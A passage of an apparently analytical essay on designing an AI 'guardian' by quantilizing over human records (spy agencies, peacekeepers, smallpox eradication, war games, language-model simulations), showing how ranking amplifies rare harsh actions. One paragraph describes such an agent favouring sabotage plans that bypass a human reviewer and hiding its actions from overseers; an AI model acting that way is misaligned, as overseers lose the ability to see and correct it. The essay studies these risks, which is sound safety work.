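Suppose an agency carries out 1,000 operations, of which 100 do serious unintended harm. Harmful operations have victims, who complain to journalists, so perhaps the public learns of half of them but only a tenth of the harmless ones. The public record then contains 50 harmful operations and 90 harmless ones, and the agency appears to do harm 36% of the time instead of 10%. But agencies also publicize their successes and hide embarrassing operations. If the public learns of half the harmless operations and a tenth of the harmful ones, the record contains 450 harmless operations and ten harmful ones, and the apparent rate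 is about 2%. The estimate of k differs by a factor of 16 between the two cases, and so does Taylor's bound. Designers could correct for the bias only if they knew what fraction of each kind of operation stays secret.

An agency that stops an attack may have to keep quiet about it to protect an informant. Officials also try to keep damaging material secret. The CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes, and the Ford White House pressed the Church Committee not to publish its report on assassinations, as the National Security Archive recounts. Covert regime change may be the best-documented part of the record, since most attempts came to light and the archives have had decades to open. But O'Rourke could count only the attempts that left some trace, so her dataset would miss a perfectly hidden success or a plot that quietly fizzled out.

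Secrecy also distorts how often actions seem to happen. People write books about coups and assassination plots, but rarely about routine work such as translating telephone calls. Suppose that agencies choose a coup in one decision out of 10,000, but an imitation model trained on published accounts estimates one in 100. If coups rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would attempt a coup in one of every 100 decisions using the true distribution, but in every decision using the model's.

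A government could remove part of the bias by giving designers its classified files, but the files have gaps too. In December 2003, one CIA station told headquarters that the agency was holding a number of detainees about whom it knew "very little", according to PBS's *CIA lost track of number of detainees* (2014). Some harms would never appear in an agency's files. The evidence of what the vaccine ruse did was on vaccination cards in Pakistani homes, and two economists had to piece it together. Scholars studying the Osirak raid have had captured records and Iraqi scientists' recollections, and they still disagree about whether the raid did more good than harm.

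### Plots that agencies have stopped

Defenders of the agencies can fairly object that scandals are a poor sample of their work, which also includes well-documented successes. In August 2006, British police arrested a group that planned to blow up airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks. MI5 had been watching the plotters, and juries later convicted several of them. In October 2010, a tip from Saudi intelligence led officials in Dubai and Britain to two bombs hidden in printer cartridges on cargo flights from Yemen. Either plot could have killed many people.

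The CIA also defended its interrogations. John Brennan, its director when the Senate committee published its findings, said detainees subjected to the harsh techniques had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks. The committee disagreed after reviewing more than six million pages of records. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, since the committee published only a summary and the full study, more than 6,700 pages long, remained classified.

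The airliner and cargo plots are the stronger part of the defence. In both, the agencies mostly watched and passed on what they knew, while police made the arrests and explosives experts dealt with the bombs. This suggests that, for a guardian's purposes, the agencies are strongest at detection. Designers might take detection from the agencies and the response from a gentler source, although mixing sources has its own problems.

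New rules seem to stop intelligence officials from repeating a particular abuse more reliably than they prevent new kinds of abuse. President Ford banned political assassination in 1976, after the Church Committee's report on the CIA and other agencies, but the CIA set up its secret prisons a quarter of a century later. Designers who used only records from after the 1976 reforms would therefore still include serious abuses.

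### A warning about a hidden laboratory

Suppose the pathogen warning concerns a secret laboratory in a country that denies its existence, and the 1,000 equally likely responses come from intelligence officers. About 990 would be attempts to learn more, such as photographing the site or finding a scientist willing to talk. The other ten might act against the laboratory directly. Two could be fairly gentle, such as paying a technician to destroy the samples. The other eight might include wrecking its equipment, kidnapping or killing its chief virologist, helping army officers overthrow the government, and asking an air force to bomb the site. Several of these have precedents. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief mentions covert actions against Iraqi and Iranian nuclear scientists, equipment on its way to Iraq, and software at an Iranian nuclear site.

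If the utility function scores each response by how likely it is to stop the pathogen, those ten could easily be the top ten. Officers would choose one of the eight harsher responses after one warning in 125, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one after four warnings in five. If agencies are also wrong about laboratories as often as the CIA was wrong about its detainees, which is a guess, the guardian would attack an innocent laboratory after about one warning in six.

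When the warning is true, the actions on this list are far more likely than the regulators' letters to stop the pathogen. They could also release it, if an explosion or power cut breaks the laboratory's containment. A government that loses one laboratory this way may build the next one underground, as Iraq hid its nuclear work after 1981.

Designers might try to avoid the violence by scoring the guardian on finding laboratories and leaving the response to people. The top ten actions might then include running fake clinics that secretly test the neighbours' blood and intercepting a whole country's communications. Human agencies have too few analysts to follow up everything they intercept, which limits how far they can intrude on people's lives. A guardian could read all of it, so it would do more harm by making the same choice.

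A human reviewer might catch some of this, but only if the guardian reports what it is doing. If the reviewer often refuses permission for sabotage, a plan that leaves her out is more likely to go ahead, so it scores higher than the same plan with a request for her approval. If one of the 1,000 responses copies the officers who hid their actions from their overseers, and it ranks in the top ten, the guardian will choose it one time in ten. Nobody would see this happen, as they would an air strike, so the designers might not find out that anything needed correcting.

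## The record of peacekeepers and of the smallpox eradication campaign

Regulators can rarely act abroad, and intelligence officers who do usually act in secret. United Nations peacekeepers and the health workers who eradicated smallpox both worked openly abroad, with the authority of an international body. Each group's work was also close to part of the guardian's job. Many peacekeepers have orders to protect civilians when a government can't or won't, and the smallpox campaign eliminated a global threat.

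### Orders to protect civilians

The UN Security Council authorizes peacekeeping missions, and member states lend the soldiers and police. Three principles limit what peacekeepers may do. The parties to the conflict must consent to their presence. Peacekeepers must be impartial, which means holding every side to the same rules and not fighting for any of them. They may use force only in self-defence or in defence of their mandate. Since 1999 the Security Council has added the protection of civilians to nearly every large mission's mandate, so defending the mandate can include shooting at people who attack a village.

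In practice this almost never happens. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services examined eight missions in its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014). Of 507 incidents involving civilians that the Secretary-General reported between 2010 and 2013, missions reported an immediate response to 101, or 20%. Even a political response counted if it came during the attack. In the ten deadliest attacks, which together killed more than 2,200 people, the missions reported doing nothing until afterwards, when they opened investigations, delivered aid and sent out more patrols.

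Peacekeepers were usually absent and did not arrive in time. Those who were present seldom used force. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had ever fired to kill.

The evaluators found several reasons. Some governments that lent troops forbade them to take certain risks, and commanders routinely asked their own capitals for advice before obeying the mission's orders. Peacekeepers felt outnumbered. Soldiers also feared a court martial or worse if they used too much force. One interviewee said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction", a line that became widely used in policy discussions, according to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020). Some missions also read their mandates too narrowly. When M23 rebels advanced on the Congolese city of Goma in late 2012, UN leaders argued that their troops could only support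 the Congolese army, which had fled, although the mandate also let the troops protect civilians on their own.

The UN's peacekeeping departments objected that the evaluators had defined force so narrowly that escorting civilians to safety didn't count, and had paid too little attention to prevention. The second complaint is fair, since the 507 incidents don't include attacks that a nearby patrol prevented. The evaluators themselves called the value of this deterrence "unquantifiable but enormous". But deterrence had already failed in the ten deadliest attacks, and better prevention elsewhere doesn't explain why nobody responded. A 2017 review still treated non-response as a central issue, according to the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018).

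### Rwanda and Srebrenica

In January 1994 an informant told Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the peacekeepers in Rwanda, that a militia was hiding weapons and preparing to kill Tutsi. Dallaire told UN headquarters that he intended to raid the arms caches. Headquarters replied that a raid went beyond his mandate and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose party ran the militia.

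The genocide began in April. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. In *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, a briefing for students, Luchetti (2019) gives the usual estimate of 800,000 deaths and says that cautious mandates, weak forces and hesitant governments have made such killing easier.

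Dallaire's warning resembles the one about the laboratory. It was an uncertain tip about hidden preparations for mass killing, and the institution responded by informing the government that was hiding them.

At Srebrenica, in Bosnia, the peacekeepers had clearer permission to fight. The UN had declared the town a "safe area", and a resolution quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum let peacekeepers, acting in self-defence, answer attacks on such areas with force. When Bosnian Serb troops attacked in July 1995, the few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers asked for air support. It came late, and it stopped after the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had taken hostage. Serb forces then killed more than 8,000 Bosniaks, as *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* recounts.

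The Dutch peacekeepers also forced people who had taken refuge at their base to leave. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men among them. It judged that the men would have had a 10% chance of escaping the Serbs if they had been able to stay.

### What ranking does to inaction

As with lenient regulators, ranking would filter out much of this passivity. The evaluators heard of only two cases in which peacekeepers had stepped in to protect civilians outside UN premises or prevented the use of heavy weapons against them. If those were the only two such responses in the 507 incidents, and they ranked at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would respond this way about 40% of the time. It would also have favoured Dallaire's raid over the visit to the president. This is one of quantilization's advantages for an agent with a duty to protect.

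People who rarely use force leave little evidence of what happens when they do. UN data suggest that no peacekeeper had ever died while standing between civilians and their attackers, but this is probably more because peacekeepers seldom tried it than because it is safe. Intervening can kill bystanders or provoke reprisals against the next village. If designers estimated k from missions that rarely fired a shot, they would miss most of this harm, and the quantilizer would then choose force up to 100 times as often as the peacekeepers did.

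The imitation model could also fail to capture why peacekeepers didn't respond. Many were too far away, which might not be true of a guardian with robots in every province. If the model learns that peacekeepers don't respond but not that they had no helicopter, it will predict inaction in situations where the same people would have acted. Coverage would then look lower than it is, and the designers might choose a smaller q to compensate.

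One option is to use only the record of bolder troops. In 2013 the Security Council authorized a brigade in Congo to carry out "targeted offensive operations", rather than giving it the usual permission to use "all necessary means". M23 surrendered the same year, and the evaluators took this as a sign that a clear mandate influences a mission's behavior more than anything else. Humanitarian workers worried that armed groups would treat them as part of the UN's military effort. The brigade's record has better coverage than other peacekeepers', but it is close to that of an army at war and lacks much of the restraint that made peacekeepers attractive.

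### Whether peacekeepers save lives

Despite these failures, large missions seem to do a lot of good. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compares the number and type of UN personnel with civilian deaths, month by month, in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. It finds that civilian killings fall substantially when the UN deploys several thousand troops together with hundreds of police.

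This doesn't contradict the 2014 evaluation. An armed group may leave a village alone because soldiers are nearby, even if the soldiers would have done little to stop an attack.

The UN doesn't choose where to send missions at random. If it sends more troops where fighting is already dying down, the missions get credit for a calm they didn't cause. If it sends them to the worst wars, the comparison understates how much the missions help. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* describes scholars as still divided on the question. Some missions can also fail disastrously even when the average result is good, as happened in Bosnia. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum points out that the mission there seemed to meet one of the conditions for success that Hultman and colleagues identify.

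The finding is less useful to a quantilizer than it looks because it concerns the number of peacekeepers, not their decisions. Much of the benefit probably comes from patrols, bases and conversations with villagers that go on for years. In an emergency, the quantilizer would rank these too low to choose them, as it would the routine work behind aviation's safety record. The study also counts killings of civilians in the conflict, so it leaves out harm that peacekeepers do in other ways.

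### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, after at least a century with no recorded cases. UN peacekeepers had recently arrived from Nepal, where cholera was circulating, and sewage from their camp had contaminated a tributary of Haiti's longest river. By early 2019 Haiti had recorded about 820,000 cases and nearly 10,000 deaths.

In 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts later upheld its immunity from their lawsuit. In 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized that the UN hadn't done enough about the outbreak, but the UN didn't accept legal responsibility.

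Replacing one group of soldiers with another is among the most routine parts of peacekeeping, and nobody involved was trying to do anything drastic. Before 2010, a designer who looked for deadly epidemics started by peacekeepers would probably have found none on this scale in six decades. Suppose the UN had rotated troops 1,000 times and only this rotation caused an epidemic. The average would be about ten deaths per rotation, and Taylor's bound at q = 0.01 would be 1,000. A designer who did the calculation in September 2010 might have put both figures at zero.

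Selection could also make the harm more frequent. Checking soldiers for cholera and building proper latrines take time, so if the utility function rewards getting troops to a crisis quickly, the rotations that skip those steps will rank higher.

### Abuse by peacekeepers

Peacekeepers have also sexually exploited and abused people they came to protect. The UN Secretary-General's *Special measures for protection from sexual exploitation and abuse* (2026) counts 51 allegations in peacekeeping and political missions in 2025, involving 57 victims, at least 13 of them children. There were 102 allegations in 2024, and the 2025 figure is the lowest since 2007.

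Peacekeepers may not be behaving better. WAM's *UN Chief calls for peace operations overhaul amid global crises* (2026) reports that a shortage of money sent thousands of them home from autumn 2025. The number of peacekeepers worldwide, including those outside the UN, fell by 17% that year, according to The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026). That drop is too small to explain why allegations fell by half, but funding cuts also hit the local organizations that receive most complaints. In Congo, which had 24 of the 51 allegations, reports reaching UN investigators dropped by more than 70%, and the Secretary-General says it is unknown how much the security situation kept people from reporting.

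Punishment is rare. Only member states can prosecute, and only one of the 47 criminal cases the UN has referred to them since 2008 has ended in a conviction. States have told the UN nothing about their progress on almost 60% of these cases. Xinhua's *UN adds new accountability measures as 500 peacekeeper paternity claims remain unresolved* (2026) reports that women have made some 800 paternity or child support claims involving peace operations since 2006, and that about 500 remain unresolved. Only 24 had succeeded by December 2025.

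Past abuse doesn't necessarily stop a country from sending troops again. In a letter published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), independent experts raised allegations that Sri Lanka was sending forces to Haiti without proper screening and without adequate accountability for earlier violations, including sexual violence on deployments abroad. The Security Council authorized the force in Haiti, but it isn't a UN peacekeeping mission.

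Sexual abuse doesn't help prevent a catastrophe, so a quantilizer has no reason to seek it out, but it has no reason to avoid it either if the utility function ignores abuse. A harm unrelated to the score is about as common among the highest-ranked actions as among the rest. If one deployment in 20 leads to abuse, so will about one in 20 of the deployments the guardian orders, and it may order many more of them. A guardian that worked entirely through robots wouldn't commit this abuse, but it could still copy the carelessness of people who seldom face consequences, for example in how it treats the local water supply.

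The lack of consequences also makes k hard to measure. A mother who doubts that a claim will succeed may never file one, so the places where peacekeepers have the most impunity may have the fewest recorded claims.

### How the campaign eradicated smallpox

Smallpox was killing perhaps two million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. The usual approach had been to vaccinate as many people as possible. In crowded countries, even high coverage could leave enough unvaccinated people for the disease to keep spreading.

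The campaign increasingly turned to surveillance and ring vaccination:

1. Search for cases, by going from house to house and by offering rewards for reports.
2. Isolate each patient, sometimes with a guard at the door.
3. Trace everyone the patient might have infected.
4. Vaccinate those people and their neighbours, which forms a ring of immune people around the case.
5. Keep watching the area until no new cases appear.

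This worked because smallpox is unusually easy to contain. It causes an obvious rash, people rarely spread it before they look ill, no animal carries it, and the vaccine can protect someone even a few days after exposure. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. An independent committee certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO ratified it in 1980, according to *Multifaceted contributions*, a history of the health workers in India.

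The smallpox eradication campaign is perhaps the closest people have come to deliberately removing a global threat. Even if other public health measures had cut smallpox deaths to a tenth of their 1967 level by 1980 and kept them there, eradication would still have saved about nine million lives since. The campaign also needed rival governments to work together, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it.

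The smallpox eradication campaign didn't remove the threat completely. The last person to die of smallpox fell ill in 1978 in Birmingham, England, where she worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory.

### Breaking down doors

Ring vaccination requires far fewer vaccinations than covering a whole country, but each refusal matters more. A family that refuses next door to a patient could keep the outbreak going, whereas a refusal in a district without smallpox hardly matters.

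The historian Paul Greenough studied what happened to such people in the last stages of the campaign in South Asia, from 1973 to 1975. American epidemiologists working for WHO intimidated local health officials and resorted to coercion. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* mentions a case Greenough describes from the Indian state of Bihar in 1975, in which health officials came to a tribal family's house with police and vaccinated the family by force. Greenough concludes that coercion helped contain the disease in the short run but caused resentment, and may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

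Some who used force thought it was plainly justified. Stanley Music, an American epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh, recalled that the teams broke down locked doors and chased people who ran away. He explained they couldn't let people die needlessly of smallpox. The campaign's leaders put more weight on its methods. D. A. Henderson, who directed it from Geneva and co-wrote WHO's official history, credited surveillance and containment with the success.

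Other historians doubt that a few foreign experts deserve so much of the credit. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication*, criticize official American histories that describe a small group bringing its wisdom from West and Central Africa to the rest of the world. *Multifaceted contributions* emphasizes careful work with communities in India and the hiring of local short-term workers. According to Nepali Times, coerced vaccination wasn't common in South Asia or elsewhere.

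If most districts got rid of smallpox through persuasion, breaking down doors may only have ended the disease some months sooner. Without force, though, a few stubborn outbreaks might have spread it back into districts that were free of it. The people who were coerced know how it harmed them, but the benefits of coercion remain uncertain because nobody can rerun the campaign without it.

Local distrust had other causes too. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how India's coercive family planning campaign made people wary of the smallpox workers, much as the CIA's fake vaccination drive later damaged other programmes in Pakistan. Polio workers later met hostility in parts of northern and eastern India, including Bihar, though it's hard to say how much of it stemmed from the smallpox campaign.

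An imitation model would have trouble getting the proportions of force and persuasion right. The Public's Radio's *The improbable victory over smallpox holds lessons for health threats in 2024* points out that white men from America, the Soviet Union and Europe have told most of the story. A chase through a village makes a better anecdote than a local worker's fifth visit to the same reluctant grandmother, so published accounts may overrepresent force. Official reports may have the opposite bias.

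### When the goal has a finish line

The historian Randall Packard, quoted in Nepali Times, noticed a tendency among aid workers to see themselves as "somehow empowered to do whatever it takes to fulfill their mission". A goal like eradication encourages this because most of the benefit depends on finishing the job.

Suppose a family that refuses vaccination has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the whole campaign to fail, and that failure would lead to two million deaths a year. Vaccinating the family by force then saves 20 lives a year on average. Almost no amount of fear or humiliation in one household outweighs that, even if the utility function counts it. The calculation could be right, but it depends on a very small probability that nobody can check. If the estimate is 1,000 times too high, the benefit shrinks to one life saved every 50 years.

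After the last smallpox outbreak, nobody in the campaign had a reason to break down another door, but the guardian's job never ends, because someone can always build another laboratory. An agent that learned from the campaign's final years could treat every warning like the last outbreak, and every person who refuses like the one who might make the whole effort fail.

### Soldiers and vaccinators at the laboratory

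Suppose peacekeepers supply the 1,000 equally likely responses to the laboratory warning. Going by the 2014 evaluation, about 800 would do nothing in time, and the ranking would discard them. The top ten might be six attempts to arrange a cordon with the local police and four in which the mission flies in fresh troops to seal off the area. This list is reasonable if the government cooperates, because a cordon might keep infected people from travelling while specialists make the laboratory safe.

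The fresh troops are the main danger. Peacekeepers would fly them in after one warning in 250, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would fly them in after two in five. If the pathogen has already leaked, soldiers from several countries will be camping beside it, and some may carry it home. If the government denies that the laboratory exists, the list could be useless, because peacekeepers are used to working with the host's consent. The designers could switch to the record of the Congo brigade, whose top ten would probably include storming the building.

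Workers from the smallpox campaign would offer little help in preventing a release, since they dealt with a disease that was already spreading. Once the pathogen was out, their responses might be the best available from any real profession. They would search for the sick, isolate them and protect everyone nearby. This approach assumes that a vaccine or treatment exists and that people look ill before they infect others, and a guardian could not count on either with an engineered pathogen.

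Suppose five of their top ten responses include searching homes by force and vaccinating anyone who resists. The campaign's workers would do this after one warning in 200, but the quantilizer would do it after half of all warnings. Some of those warnings would be false, and families would learn to expect police at the door whenever a child had a fever, so they might start hiding sick relatives. Surveillance depends on people reporting illness, so the guardian could contain one outbreak by force and then hear about the next one two weeks too late.

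## Experiments with people and language models in crisis exercises

The records of regulators, intelligence officers and peacekeepers come from jobs that differ from the guardian's. An exercise can match the guardian's job more closely, because its organizers can invent a crisis, appoint people to an office that doesn't exist, and write down what those people decide. They can also put the same crisis to many people, which rarely happens in real life.

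### Stanislav Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when the computers showed that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov's job was to pass such alerts to his superiors, and Soviet protocol called for a nuclear counterattack. Instead, he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

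In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), an interview thirty years after the alert, Petrov gave two reasons for doubting it. Radar operators had seen no missiles, although the rules required him to rely on the computers. The alert also looked suspiciously strong, since a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks. Even so, he put the odds that it was real at 50-50, and he knew that no missiles were coming only after 23 minutes. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm.

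One decision is very weak evidence about a distribution. If only one officer in 20 would have dismissed the alert, there was a 5% chance that such an officer would be on duty that night. So by the usual 95% standard, Petrov's choice is compatible with any dismissal rate from 5% to 100%, and his own account suggests a rate near the bottom of that range.

Suppose 5% of officers would dismiss the alert and 95% would report it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always choose whichever response its utility function ranks higher, because either is common enough to fill the top 1%. If its utility function rewarded early warning of attacks, it would report the false alarm every time, even though the base distribution includes officers who would dismiss it, as Petrov did.

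### Senior officials in Cold War games

In a war game, players play governments or commanders and respond to an invented conflict. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of American games to ask why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Ludvik (2019), reviewing Pauly's work in *Article Review 120*, writes that the records cover 26 games between 1958 and 1972 and that the players included senior political and military leaders.

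When players decided against a nuclear attack, they mostly gave practical reasons. Fear of retaliation came up in 12 games, the lack of any military need in nine, and damage to reputation in eight. Ethics came up in only three and concern about precedent in one. Ludvik finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one game, the designers had made small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could, but the players still didn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly classed that game as ambiguous, although the players' reason could well count as a lack of military need.

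The officials seem to have found the games realistic. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Defense Department aide, remarked that events showed how realistic the strategist Thomas Schelling's games had been. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took part in both war games and real crises where nuclear war was possible.

The players' reasons matter because they might not apply to a guardian. If officials hold back mainly because they fear retaliation, they may show much less restraint towards a small country with a secret laboratory than towards the Soviet Union. A model that had learned their reasoning correctly would predict this difference, so the guardian's base distribution would include force rarely against strong countries but fairly often against weak ones.

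Ludvik takes the shortage of ethical arguments as evidence that few policymakers felt a strong moral taboo against nuclear weapons. But people don't always talk about the values they act on. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines games played in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organization that worked on nuclear strategy. Many of RAND's staff had fled or lived through the Second World War, and Emery argues that moral judgement emerged as people physically played the games. By Emery's account, later games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. So a written record of a game might leave out some of what restrained the players, and a model trained on the record might not learn it.

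Twenty-six games are too few for a base distribution. Even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon in any of them, the true rate of use could still be as high as about 11%. The games also posed different crises, so they aren't repeated measurements of one decision. Designers couldn't easily get more data by recruiting volunteers, because Pauly found that the senior officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s.

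### The same crisis for many teams

More recent games are designed to be repeated. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same crisis to 48 teams, made up of 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds. The teams played advisers to the American president. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia boats had gathered near an American aircraft carrier group in the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation with China.

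In the first of two moves, each team recommended a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Across teams, the organizers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction. Only China's reaction had a statistically detectable effect on what people chose.

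Teams tended to be consistent, but less so if they started by de-escalating. The chance of aggressive actions in the second move was 94% after an aggressive first move and still 65% after a de-escalatory one. Designers who judged a reference actor by its first response to a crisis would therefore learn rather little about how it behaves once something has gone wrong.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports another experimental game, which tested whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. A side's overconfidence in its ability to hack its enemy was more dangerous than its fear of being hacked. This result is troubling for a guardian, which would probably have much better grounds for confidence than any human player. A model that had learned from these games might predict that people with the guardian's abilities would act aggressively.

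### A pandemic and a rogue AI

RAND now runs exercises about crises that very capable AI might cause. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran this exercise ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. The scenario is close to the laboratory warning, except that the pathogen has already escaped.

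The participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only added to them, and on whether they chose to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs of a second scenario, which concerns rogue AI agents. The two-hour exercise was designed for 10 to 16 players, who acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer systems, with no known motive.

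The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A mistaken belief about the attacker could therefore change a quantilizer's whole upper tail. If the agent wrongly blamed China, measures that make sense only against China might take all of the top ten places in a list of 1,000 responses.

Many players also thought that an effective response to rogue agents on this scale might be nearly impossible with current capabilities. In terms of Taylor's theory, they estimated their own coverage as close to zero. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, sturdier infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, all of which someone would have had to prepare before the attack.

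Crisis exercises might be more useful if organizers put the players in office ten years before the crisis and asked what they would build. Players could propose early-warning systems and backup communications, which are much gentler than most emergency measures. They would need to write long plans, though, and two hours isn't enough time for that.

RAND designed both exercises to find gaps in American preparations, and the published findings are mainly lists of issues and needs. To build a base distribution, designers would also need to know how many players favoured each response, including any response that the group persuaded a player to drop.

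### What an exercise leaves out

Players in a crisis exercise know that nobody will die. This might make them bolder, since they can try a plan to see what happens. They might also be more cautious than usual, because their colleagues are watching and a reckless choice would be embarrassing. Petrov said he felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan and for a while couldn't move. A two-hour exercise that requires no preparation is unlikely to reproduce that feeling.

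The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues that players at least behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do. An article on War on the Rocks makes the related point that games are valuable where there is almost no real evidence, as with nuclear war between states. Both points apply to the guardian, but they support exercises only as the best available evidence, which could still be far from good enough for Taylor's bound. If real officials would order a strike once in 1,000 warnings and players do so once in 10,000, designers would set k for that harm at a tenth of its proper value.

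The script matters at least as much as the stakes. Players usually choose from a list of options, such as the 21 actions in the Taiwan Strait game or the proposals from pretend staff in RAND's exercises. An action that isn't on the list can hardly enter the base distribution, and listing an action makes it look more normal than the player might otherwise have thought it. A script can also make trouble unavoidable. In the Taiwan Strait game, the president used the weapon even if a team had advised against it, so good judgement in the first move couldn't prevent the misfire.

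A scenario's wording can also change the answers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes how people who oppose nuclear weapons become more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rise. People appalled by a strike that kills thousands may support it if the alternative is an attack that kills millions. A guardian's crises would nearly always have millions of deaths on one side of the comparison, so the scenario's writer could make almost any response look like the lesser evil.

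Organizers also choose scenarios because they are interesting, which distorts how often disasters seem to happen. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and three ended in general nuclear war, according to the blog post *Nuclear War Games* (2024). The think tank's report, which The Republic of Agora (2024) republished, examined what creates pressure to use nuclear weapons and what happens if somebody does. It wasn't meant to estimate how likely nuclear use is, so a designer shouldn't treat one in five as a probability. *Politically Unthinkable* examines why people use nuclear weapons in scenarios when nobody has used them in practice since 1945, and suggests that scenarios should include more of the political obstacles.

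RAND selects players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective. An exercise for a guardian of the whole world would presumably also need players from China, India and Nigeria, who might react differently if an American-built machine planned to seal off one of their cities. Designers can correct this bias by inviting other people, which isn't possible with a historical case such as 1962, where the officeholders are fixed.

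The small number of players is harder to fix. With 48 teams, the top hundredth is less than half of one team. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that drew only on those teams' decisions would always copy whichever team scored highest, which amounts to maximizing over 48 options. If that team had recommended something reckless, the agent would do it every time. To have ten teams in the top hundredth, organizers would need 1,000 teams, or about 4,500 experts for each crisis. At the average size of RAND's pandemic exercises, 1,000 runs would take nearly 12,000 people.

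### Language models as cheap players

A language model can produce 1,000 answers to the same crisis for far less than 1,000 teams would cost. The usual method is best-of-N, with a description of the office and the crisis as the prompt. Designers might generate 1,000 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or pick at random from the top ten.

Picking the single best of 1,000 answers can make an action up to 1,000 times as likely as it was in the model. Picking at random among the top ten of the same 1,000 makes it at most 100 times as likely, because each answer in the top ten has only a one in ten chance of being chosen. This second method approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

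Both guarantees are relative to what the model writes after reading the prompt, and the prompt itself acts like a very small q, as Carey warned. The reason is a simple rule of probability. The chance of an answer given a prompt is the chance of the two together divided by the chance of the prompt, so it is at most

(chance of the answer in human writing) / (chance of the prompt).

This has the same form as Taylor's limit, D(a)/q, with the chance of the prompt in place of q.

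A fairer q is the share of human writing that puts anybody in a situation like the guardian's, rather than the probability of the briefing's exact text. If each word of a 300-word briefing had a one in ten chance of following the words before it, the whole text would have a probability of one in 10^300, and the warning would imply that every long prompt is useless. Most of that improbability comes from the exact choice of words, and a differently worded briefing would get similar answers. But the share of writing about similar situations is also tiny, and each extra detail in the briefing makes it smaller.

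A crisis exercise can put real people in an equally improbable situation without making them dangerous. The organizers know who is taking part, and a strange briefing doesn't turn a minister into someone else. A language model predicts what the likely author of a document would write, so a strange prompt can change who that author is as well as the situation. For a prompt to work like an invitation to an exercise, designers would have to be able to name the people they want and get answers typical of those people.

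### Models against human experts

Lamparth and colleagues tested this on the Taiwan Strait game. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of experts, using player descriptions based on the real participants. Changing the players' backgrounds made no statistically significant difference to the models' choices. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference either.

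If a model acts much the same whether it is told to play pacifists or sociopaths, telling it to play "a wise and cautious health minister" is unlikely to make it act like one. The models' choices were at least somewhat similar to those of the experts as a group. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. Three models are too few to show a trend, but these results don't suggest that the more capable models were closer to people.

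Some of the agreement may also be due to the small human sample. An action that one of 48 teams chose is hard to distinguish statistically from one that nobody would choose, but the difference could change what a quantilizer does.

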